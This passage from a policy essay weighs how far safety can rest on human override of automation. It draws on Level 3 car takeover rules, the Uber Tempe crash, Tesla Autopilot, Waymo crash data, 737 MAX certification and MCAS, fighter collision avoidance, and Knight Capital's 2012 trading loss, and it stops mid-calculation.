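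If designers allow only the median takeover time, about half of drivers will need longer. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) therefore suggests looking at the whole range of times. A small experiment provides little evidence about the slowest drivers. Even if all 26 drivers had taken over within ten seconds, the same calculation used for a run of planted dangers would show, with 95% confidence, only that at least about 89% of drivers would do so.

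### Ten seconds, then a stop

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) allows for drivers who are slow to take over by not relying on them to respond in time. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods, at up to 130 km/h, on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and oncoming traffic is physically separated. The treaty record, United Nations (2020), lists 57 parties to the regulation, which has been in force since January 2021.

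When the system reaches a situation it can't handle, it must ask the driver to take over, using a visual signal together with a sound or vibration. It must keep driving in the meantime and intensify the warning within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre, slowing to a standstill with its hazard lights on. The manoeuvre may start no earlier than ten seconds after the request, or at once if the car or its automation has failed severely.

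At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in those ten seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared, the most the regulation normally allows for this manoeuvre, takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator would have taken over more than six seconds after the car had stopped.

The car also has to check that a driver is available before it needs one. It must have detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the past 30 seconds. Otherwise it must give a warning at once and, within 15 seconds, ask the driver to take over. Suppose the driver falls asleep at 130 km/h. A car that used the full 30 and 15 seconds, and then started its manoeuvre as early as it could, would have to drive itself safely for about 64 seconds before coming to rest.

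The system must also handle emergencies itself. The United Nations regulation requires it to avoid every collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and to brake as hard as the car can if necessary. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian crossing its path, even though pedestrians aren't supposed to be there. The manufacturer must demonstrate these abilities to an inspection body, with tests on a track and on public roads.

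The ten seconds are therefore for handing over the rest of the journey, for instance before the car leaves a motorway, not for avoiding a crash. Because the car stops if nobody responds, regulators can approve it without knowing what share of drivers would respond in time, and they rely very little on the driver for safety.

After a severe failure, the system may no longer meet the regulation's requirements. It then only has to aim to make a safe handover possible, so a driver who takes over might still prevent a crash. Stopping can also be dangerous if it leaves the car in a motorway lane. The regulation partly addresses this by letting a system operate above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder.

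It also limits the override. A driver who grabs the wheel after a request to take over gets control only if the car confirms that the driver is paying attention. The car may also weaken or ignore steering or pedal input that would cause an imminent collision. A rule that required only an override would probably have forbidden both limits.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo that had been driving itself for 19 minutes with an Uber employee behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

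| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classes her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Changes the label repeatedly between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Places an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
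| 1.2 | Places a bicycle fully in the car's path, recognises an emergency and withholds braking | Still looking down |
| About 1.0 | Still withholding braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The software detected an object more than five seconds before the crash. But each time it relabeled the object, it discarded the record of where the object had been, so it kept predicting that Herzberg was standing still or moving along the next lane. Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

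Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason, so they designed the software to wait one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. If the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit, the software did not brake hard just to soften the impact. Hard braking might have given Herzberg a better chance. By a rough calculation that ignores the time braking force takes to build up, braking at the software's limit starting 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to under 20.

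The operator got 0.2 seconds' warning, whereas the UN rule requires at least 10 seconds between a request to take over and the start of the stop.

Uber relied on the operator in other ways too. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's design switched both off whenever its software was driving. Uber and Volvo thought the two radar systems could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two to one, while General Motors' Cruise used two, according to Fortune (2019).

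This is an example of safety credit, because Uber gave up automatic braking and a second person to watch the road, and relied on one employee to make up for both. A camera in the car faced the driver's seat, so Uber could have checked whether that employee was paying attention, but it rarely reviewed operators' behaviour. Recordings from that night show the operator looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including one continuous stretch of 26.5 seconds. Phone records show that a television programme was streaming during the trip.

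NTSB investigators thought an attentive operator could have saved Herzberg. Police found that the car could brake on that road at an average of 0.92 g, which would stop it from 44 mph in about 22 metres. At 44 mph the car covers that distance in 1.1 seconds, so an operator who takes 1.5 seconds to react would have to see the danger about 2.6 seconds before impact to stop in time. Herzberg appears on the car's video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that people could see considerably better than it appears on the video. Even braking too late to stop would have given Herzberg more time to get clear.

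About 19 minutes before the crash, the same operator had taken control of the car three seconds after an alert that the system was disengaging. The operator was therefore able to take over when alerted, but in the final seconds before the crash the alert came too late. This is only one person on one evening, but I can think of few clearer illustrations of the difference between supervising a system and responding to an alert.

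Arizona prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 they charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide, and in 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The operator took the criminal blame, much as Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone predicts. The accident investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but they also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's lax supervision of testing and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk.

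Uber then restored the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time, and made Volvo's emergency braking available while its own software was driving. Fortune reported that Uber also told investigators its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact. If Uber's estimate is roughly right, the operator would not have needed to intervene with the revised software.

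### Tesla's attempt to keep drivers watching

Tesla gave its customers a similar supervising job. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road throughout. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, opened an investigation in 2021 after Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency vehicles stopped at the roadside. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part. It concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how much it allowed them to do.

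In December 2023, while that investigation was still open, Tesla recalled about two million US cars for a software update. The update made alerts more prominent, added checks when a driver switched on automatic steering, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla was in effect trying to make drivers more reliable at overriding the system.

NHTSA opened a second inquiry in April 2024 into whether the repair worked, because cars with the update were still crashing. It also noted that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. A count of crashes can't show whether the update worked, since two million cars would have some crashes even if it worked well. The regulator needs the number of crashes per mile driven with Autopilot on, before and after the update. IIHS complains of a similar gap in the federal data on driverless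 cars, because companies must report crashes but not miles.

In August 2025, a Florida jury found a Tesla driver two-thirds responsible and the company one-third responsible for a 2019 crash. The driver, who was using Autopilot, had reached for a dropped phone, run through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla's share came to about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla blamed the driver and said it would appeal.

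The driver had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control and made the car more dangerous. Under the UN regulation for Level 3 cars, pressing the accelerator must not stop the system from meeting its safety requirements. Tesla's Level 2 system did not have to meet that rule, and its designers had trusted the driver's judgment over the system's.

The verdict gives manufacturers a reason to care whether drivers are watching, because they can no longer assume that a distracted driver will be held solely liable. But it came six years after the crash, and a jury decides only whether a design was defective in the case before it, without setting a standard for how many drivers a monitoring system must keep attentive.

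### Nobody at the wheel

If a driver who could take over were essential to safety, cars without one should crash more often. The best evidence comes from Waymo, whose robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. The company calculates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
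|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row amounts to about three crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

The human figures come from police reports and official estimates of miles driven by passenger vehicles, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crowded districts have more crashes. Because people don't report every crash to the police, it also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are missing from the records. This assumption makes the comparison more favorable to Waymo, but without it the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

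Waymo acknowledges that it can't adjust for the time of day, although people crash more often late at night. Its benchmark also covers all human drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. The figures show that the cars do better than the drivers now on those streets, but not that they would do better than a sober, attentive driver. Deaths are even harder to compare, because Americans suffer only a little over one road death per 100 million miles, and even 271 million miles is too few for a precise estimate.

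An independent study also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers, though by a smaller margin. IIHS researchers read the crash reports that companies had filed from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. The underlying paper, *Rise of the machines*, also reports that Level 4 cars were unlikely to be the striking vehicle or the main contributor to a crash.

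Nobody has compared the same Waymo cars with and without a supervising driver under the same conditions, so this evidence doesn't prove that a supervisor would make them less safe. But it is hard to see how such a driver could stay alert. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a car averaging 20 mph would have one about every 75,000 hours, or about every 37 years for a full-time supervisor. Even then, the supervisor might be unable to prevent the crash, for example if another driver hit the stationary car from behind. Bainbridge's point about automation that rarely needs help is therefore especially relevant here.

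The record also covers only Waymo. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage. A regulator who let every developer remove the driver because of Waymo's figures would be using evidence about one company to approve the others.

US law has been slow to adapt to cars without drivers. Regulators wrote the federal safety standards for cars with a human driver, and the car brake standard requires a foot control. In 2022, NHTSA revised its crash-protection rules to cover vehicles without a steering wheel. In August 2025, it granted Amazon-owned Zoox an exemption to demonstrate robotaxis with no steering wheel or pedals, and a month later it announced plans to revise more of the standards.

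A car can have manual controls without having a driver who can take over. Waymo's cars have steering wheels, but nobody sits behind them on a driverless trip. The wheel may still be useful to a firefighter who has to move a stalled car, but it contributes nothing to the crash rates above. A rule requiring a steering wheel would check only that the car has one.

### Help from a remote operator

Driverless cars can still get help from people. Waymo says that when its software can't determine something, such as which lane is open around roadworks, it can send a question to a remote employee, who can answer or suggest a route. The employee doesn't steer the car. The software remains in control and can reject the suggestion.

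An employee cannot override a car that can reject their advice. But if the car waits for an answer before it moves, the employee's answer works like an approval step. The employee can help only if the software detects that it should request help, and only where the car can wait safely. Remote driving would give the employee manual control, but it would add network delay to the driver's reaction time. At 45 mph, a car travels another five metres during each extra quarter-second of delay.

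Remote staff can also run short when many cars need them at once. If 1,000 cars each ask one question every ten hours, and each question takes 30 seconds to answer, one person can just about keep up on average. If all 1,000 ask within the same ten minutes, the company needs 50 people. Something like this happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's software could mostly handle dark junctions unaided by treating them as four-way stops, but it sometimes asked staff for confirmation first. The company said that a spike in these requests caused delays, and stationary robotaxis added to the congestion.

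### When manual control helps

Drivers are useful when the car can stay safe without them until they are ready to take over. A planned motorway exit or a slow change in the weather gives them minutes of notice, and if the car has already stopped, they can take as long as they need. But an inattentive driver will usually miss a hazard that develops in two or three seconds, and even an attentive one has little time to respond.

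In a Level 3 car, the risk after each takeover request depends on both the driver and the automatic stop used if the driver doesn't respond. If one driver in 20 fails to respond within ten seconds, and one automatic stop in 100 goes wrong, the handover fails once in 2,000 requests, compared with once in 20 without the automatic stop. The 1-in-2,000 figure holds only if whatever disabled the automation, such as a loss of electrical power, can't also disable the stop.

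The same reasoning applies to ISO 26262, the car-safety standard, which takes account of how easily a driver could control a failure. Test-track results from drivers who expect trouble are weak evidence that someone who has been reading for an hour could do the same.

A car must therefore brake for emergencies without waiting for its driver, keep driving safely throughout a handover, and stop somewhere reasonably safe if nobody takes over. It must also detect when it needs the driver to take over. A trial that only times drivers' responses to alerts will miss every case in which the car should have alerted the driver but didn't. Testers also need to put the car in situations it can't handle and record how often it alerts the driver early enough for them to take over.

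## Does pilot intervention lower the proof demanded? Evidence from aircraft certification

Airline pilots are much better prepared to take over than drivers. They rehearse emergencies in simulators, work in pairs and often have some altitude to spare when something fails. If regulators can safely count on anyone to step in, it should be an airline crew. Certification rules do give safety credit for crew intervention, and that credit can be far larger than the tenfold risk reduction that process plants usually allow for a person's intervention.

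### Severity classes and permitted probabilities

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to show what would happen if each of its systems failed. In the United States it must satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) under a rule known as 14 CFR 25.1309. Guidance that the FAA issued in 1988 describes a "logical and acceptable inverse relationship" between how likely a failure is and how much damage it does. The current guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), attaches a probability to each class of severity:

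| Class | Typical effect | Highest permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | The crew has much more work or less control | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | The crew is overloaded, or a few people die or suffer serious injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many people die, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

A single fault must not be able to cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely the fault is.

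A failure's class depends on its outcome, which can depend on how the pilots respond. Suppose a software fault pushes an aircraft's nose down. If nobody responds, the aircraft crashes, so the failure is catastrophic. If the manufacturer assumes that the pilots will notice and correct it, the failure might count as major, because the result is a few seconds of hard work for them. The manufacturer may then let it happen 10,000 times as often, and may be able to rely on one sensor instead of two.

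A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year could have this major failure 30 times a year. The number of crashes depends on how often the crews fail to correct it:

| Share of failures that crews don't correct | Crashes in the fleet |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | One in 333 years |
| 1 in 100 | One in about three years |
| 1 in 10 | Three a year |

Only the first row meets the limit for catastrophic failures. By the break-even formula, crews have to prevent 99.99% of the crashes to offset a 10,000-fold increase in the hazard.

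Manufacturers did not have to show that crews were this reliable. The NTSB's September 2019 report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* explains that FAA guidance let manufacturers assume that crews would respond appropriately, but they had to show, among other things, that they had designed the controls and warnings to minimise crew errors. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry had warned that nobody had a method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

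### The autopilot's off switch

Aviation also has an override mandate. Under 14 CFR 25.1329, each control wheel must have a control that quickly disengages the autopilot and that the pilot can reach while flying. Disengaging the autopilot under normal conditions must cause no more than a minor disturbance to the flight path, and a distinctive light and sound must alert both pilots. Pushing against the autopilot without disengaging it must not create a hazard.

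The manufacturer also has to assess the effects of the switch failing, using the same severity classes as for any other equipment. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such requirement. But the aviation rule doesn't cover the pilot's ability to fly the aircraft once the autopilot is off, which was the problem on Air France Flight 447. It also applies only to the autopilot and automatic thrust control. The software behind the two 737 MAX crashes operated only when the autopilot was off, so the disconnect button could not stop it.

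### How cars credit the driver

Car engineers make a similar allowance under ISO 26262, the international standard for failures of electrical and electronic systems in cars. They rate each hazard for severity, for how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter, and for controllability, the share of drivers or other people involved who could avoid the harm. Together the ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development and testing.

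For the most severe and frequent hazards, the level is D if fewer than 90% of people could avoid harm, C if at least 90% could, and B if at least 99% could. The standard's target for random hardware failures is one per 100 million hours at level D and one per 10 million hours at levels C and B. Relying on the driver therefore loosens this target by at most a factor of ten, although level B also requires less rigorous development.

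The standard's annex accepts 20 test runs without a failure as evidence for the 90% rating. At 95% confidence, 20 such runs support a success rate of only about 86%, and 29 are needed to support 90%. The annex also states that testing the 99% rating may take an impractical number of people, so engineers have to rely on judgement, and the larger allowance tends to rest on weaker evidence.

### One sensor on the 737 MAX

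Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS acted when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could stop or reverse it with a thumb switch on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS started again five seconds later.

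Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, killing all 346 people aboard the two planes. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading had set off MCAS.

Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, alternating between flights. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that Boeing had not rated the hazard severely enough to require input from a second. The sensors are on the outside of the fuselage, where birds and airport equipment can hit them, and CNN counted at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that failed or had to be repaired, replaced or adjusted. A Boeing engineer had asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the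 failure of a single sensor.

Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for a US Air Force tanker, so it could evidently have made the 737 MAX's version less dependent on the crew. The tanker's version used at least two sensors, acted only once per activation, and had limited power to push the nose down. The pilot could stop it by pulling back on the stick.

### Where the four seconds came from

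Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. According to the NTSB, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, immediately trim the aircraft back towards level flight, and follow the runaway-stabiliser procedure if the stabiliser kept moving. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* gives a reaction time of four seconds or less as one reason for the rating.

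The FAA brought together experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine the certification. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), traces the four seconds to guidance for test pilots. When testing a failure in flight, these pilots often allow one second for recognition and wait another three before they act. Manufacturers seem to have used these figures to predict what an ordinary crew would do, although a test pilot knows which failure is coming. The three-second figure goes back at least to 1968, when pilots watched their autopilots constantly.

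The reviewers found no studies to support the assumed time, but they did find a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer, even for events they expected. Yet a manufacturer had to justify its assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second. Boeing originally limited each activation to 0.6 degrees, which MCAS would have reached in just over two seconds, so a crew that took ten seconds to respond would have faced no more movement than one that took four. In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees to improve handling near a stall at low speed. A crew that took ten seconds would now face 2.5 degrees of movement, more than twice the roughly 1.1 degrees faced by a crew that took four.

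Boeing's pilots tested the stronger version of MCAS in a simulator and kept its hazard rating. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the software after the change. Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would trim the aircraft back each time. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few activations.

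Boeing's simulator tests measured pilots' responses to an easier emergency than the one the accident crews faced. Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turning, felt the control column get heavier and noticed the nose drop. In the accidents, a faulty sensor also made the captain's column shake to warn of a stall that wasn't happening, and alerts showed that speed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how so many warnings at once would affect the crew.

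Even an easier test had shown that pilots might respond too slowly. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing tested a stabiliser runaway during a tightening turn in a simulator in 2012. One pilot, helped by teamwork, responded in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer then asked colleagues whether they should reclassify the hazard as catastrophic, since some pilots might not recognise the problem quickly enough. In six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, Boeing rated this failure as hazardous if pilots reacted in a typical time and catastrophic if they reacted slowly. Boeing could find no record of giving any of these documents to the FAA.

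Two trials can't establish a failure rate, and airliners rarely fly turns like that one. But if only one response in 10,000 were too slow, the chance of seeing at least one slow response in two trials would be about 1 in 5,000. The result was a strong reason to run more trials before assuming that pilots are that reliable.

Boeing also got the FAA to agree to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. After the Lion Air crash, a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that the "function and trained pilot are part of the system". A union official objected that the Lion Air pilots hadn't known MCAS was on the aircraft. Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong, according to CBS News.

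### Why the cutout switches did not save Flight 302

The 737 MAX had another override, a pair of switches that cut power to the stabiliser motor. They worked the day before the Lion Air crash, when another crew flew the same aircraft with the same sensor fault. After several activations the captain cut the power, restored it, saw the problem return and cut it again. The crew then trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. The crew on the crash flight kept using the thumb switches instead.

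After that crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots to use the cutout switches if this happened. The Ethiopian crew apparently did so after MCAS had activated twice. The captain had only partly reversed the first activation, so the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down even after the thumb switch fully countered the second.

The switches disconnected the pilots' electric trim as well as MCAS. After that, the crew could move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand. The Joint Authorities Technical Review explains that this takes more force the faster the aircraft is flying and the further out of trim it is. Pilots therefore needed to bring the aircraft back into trim electrically before they cut the power. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the force needed to turn the wheel. The reviewers wanted the procedure to emphasise more strongly that pilots should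 trim first, and wanted the FAA to consider what happens when a crew gets the order wrong.

The Ethiopian pilots had to keep pulling on their control columns to hold the nose up. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief nose-up commands from the electric trim, which suggests that the crew had turned its power back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again.

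The crew had also left the engines near take-off power, so the aircraft sped up and the wheel became harder to turn. When Ethiopia published its final report in 2022, the NTSB objected that it included too little about the crew's performance, and argued that a crew following the existing procedures could have recovered the aircraft. Even if that is true, a manufacturer that relies on pilots has to allow for crews who make mistakes under pressure. One of the three crews known to have faced this failure landed safely.

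In December 2018, between the two crashes, the FAA estimated how many more there would be if Boeing didn't fix MCAS. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said at a hearing a year later that the estimate was as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA had assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds. That reliability would be excellent for a person in a process plant, but it was far too low for a failure this dangerous and this common.

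### New software and new rules

The FAA (2021) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands among the safety issues that Boeing had to resolve before the aircraft could return to service. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once for each steep-angle event, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. They also have to train for it in a simulator. The first three changes matter most because they make the aircraft much less dependent on a quick response from pilots.

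Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. For significant design changes, the FAA must now require safety assessments that consider "realistic" pilot response times. Manufacturers must disclose any system that moves the flight controls without a direct command from the pilot. The FAA must also check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical new feature before it lets a manufacturer approve that feature on its behalf. This last requirement addresses a weakness of the MAX programme, in which the FAA had handed approval of documents about MCAS to Boeing.

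The FAA rewrote the safety assessment rule in August 2024. According to NIST's *FAA Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B* (2024), the rule is meant to make assessments more comprehensive and consistent, partly to reduce the risk from new flight-control technology. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), also covers hidden faults that leave an aircraft one failure away from disaster. In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review had complained that manufacturers could still use "geriatric guidance" because the FAA had not acted on recommendations from 2001.

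Neither the act nor the new rule limits how much credit a manufacturer can take for crew intervention, and neither requires it to measure how often crews fail. "Realistic" is an improvement on a figure with no studies behind it, but a manufacturer and a regulator can still disagree about what the word means. The NTSB had wanted the FAA to go further by developing validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots and requiring manufacturers to use them.

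### Accidents that pilots averted

The MAX crashes could understate how well pilots can intervene. In October 2008, bad sensor data made the flight computers of Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, pitch the nose down twice over the Indian Ocean. The movements threw people against the ceiling and injured more than 100. The underlying failure was much like the one on the MAX, but this time the override worked, and the crew regained control and landed at the nearest suitable airport. Even so, the first movement injured many people before the pilots could respond.

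Three months later, a flock of geese disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 just after take-off from New York. The pilots landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. No designer had programmed a response to that combination of altitude, position and damage, so the case supports the argument that people can handle failures nobody planned for.

Most successful pilot interventions attract no attention. A working group of FAA and industry experts reported in 2013 that crews deal with an equipment malfunction on about one flight in five. Many of those faults would have been harmless, so the figure doesn't show how many crashes pilots prevent. But in the five years before the Joint Authorities Technical Review, airliners worldwide had about one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights under rules that gave a good deal of credit for pilot intervention.

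However, a safe flying record with pilots on board does not prove that every assumption about pilots is sound, because they may handle common, well-rehearsed failures very well but respond poorly to a confusing one they have never seen.

### When the machine should prevail

Fighter pilots sometimes lose consciousness in hard turns, or fly into the ground because they are concentrating on a target. Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. In 2016 it recovered the aircraft of a student who had passed out. The Air Force credits the system with saving at least ten pilots.

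The pilot can override the system, but it acts without asking for approval, because an unconscious pilot could not give it. The designers also made it activate only at almost the last moment, so that it would rarely interfere with a pilot who was flying low on purpose. The machine is the backup for the person, which reverses the usual arrangement.

People can also cause a disaster by overruling good automatic advice. On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo aircraft were on course to collide near Überlingen in southern Germany. Their collision-avoidance systems issued coordinated instructions for the passenger jet to climb and the cargo aircraft to descend. But an air traffic controller, who was working alone and did not know about those instructions, told the passenger jet's crew to descend, and they did. The cargo crew followed their own system's instruction, so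 both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

If both crews had obeyed their systems, or if the cargo crew had stayed level, the aircraft would probably have missed each other. One crew's override was dangerous because the other crew's safety depended on what the first crew did. International rules now direct pilots to follow the collision-avoidance system even if a controller says otherwise. Pilots can still override the system because they fly the manoeuvre themselves, but the rules discourage them from doing so to follow a controller with older information.

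### Taking a pilot away

Manufacturers have proposed letting one airline pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of the idea, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, and published the results in 2025. The researchers concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could yet show that this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The remaining pilot might fall ill or doze off, would have nobody to cross-check decisions, and would sometimes need to use the toilet. The resting pilot might take many minutes to become fully alert after waking.

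EASA's finding is that proof is missing, which doesn't show how many more accidents there would be, but it does support giving a second pilot some credit. In Boeing's 2012 simulator test, too, the fast response involved more teamwork than the slow one.

The study also shows that regulators require a company that wants to remove a pilot to prove that flying stays as safe, but did not require Boeing to prove that two pilots could make up for a single sensor. Both cases depend on what pilots contribute to safety, so regulators should ask for similar evidence in each.

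### Earning the credit

A simulator trial could support a tenfold credit for airline crews if the crews don't know what is coming and the simulator reproduces every alarm and control force the real failure would cause. Supporting the 10,000-fold difference between major and catastrophic failures would take nearly 30,000 recoveries in a row, and no manufacturer will run that many trials.

A strict tenfold limit would be a problem for failures that pilots demonstrably handle well. An engine failure just after take-off can be fatal if nobody responds, and engines fail far too often to meet a limit of one in a billion hours. But pilots rehearse this failure throughout their careers, and airlines have decades of records of how crews handled real ones. That experience can justify more credit than a simulator trial could. MCAS had no such record, and most of the pilots expected to correct it had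 never heard of it.

Regulators should therefore base the amount of credit for pilot intervention on evidence about the particular failure, and they also need to know what happens when the crew responds late or wrongly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommends that the FAA re-examine every major hazard that depends mainly on crew action, to see whether it could be catastrophic. If it could, and the crew's reliability is uncertain, the manufacturer should change the design. Boeing could have started by having MCAS check the second sensor already on the aircraft.

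## Does halting prevent harm? Evidence from trading rules

Unlike an airliner in flight, a stock exchange can stop within seconds, and exchanges have halted trading often enough for researchers to study what happens next. Like AI agents, trading programs act much faster than the people who supervise them.

US markets use three kinds of halt:

| Halt | What triggers it | What stops |
|---|---|---|
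| Market-wide circuit breaker | The S&P 500 share index falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | All trading in shares and share options, for 15 minutes at the first two levels and for the rest of the day at the third |
| Price band | The price of one share reaches a limit set around its recent price | Trades outside the band, and then all trading in that share if the price stays at the limit |
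| A firm's own kill switch | Someone at the firm, or its software, detects a problem | That firm's orders |

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a technician had missed one of eight servers in a software update, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

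The servers split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. They still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg. The 2012 update reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. Seven servers had the new software and handled the signal correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it. From 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

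Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior employees saw large holdings building up in one account. They couldn't quickly tell where the holdings came from, because the account mixed trades from several sources. Their monitoring tool raised no alarms, did not display the account's limit, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

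The technology team then tried to find the fault while the servers kept trading. In one attempt, it removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which made them run Power Peg too. Restoring an earlier version is one of the measures officials would consider under the AI Kill Switch Act, but at Knight the earlier version was the dangerous one.

Knight's weakest step was deciding to stop its servers. It could evidently stop them, since it eventually did, and its staff noticed the trouble early, though not its cause. But the SEC faulted Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and Knight's staff tried to diagnose the problem while the servers kept running. They needed to be free to stop the servers before they knew the cause, as a machine operator can with an emergency stop.

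An automatic stop would have been better still. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. By the end, Knight's unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, Knight was adding about $2.5 million a second:

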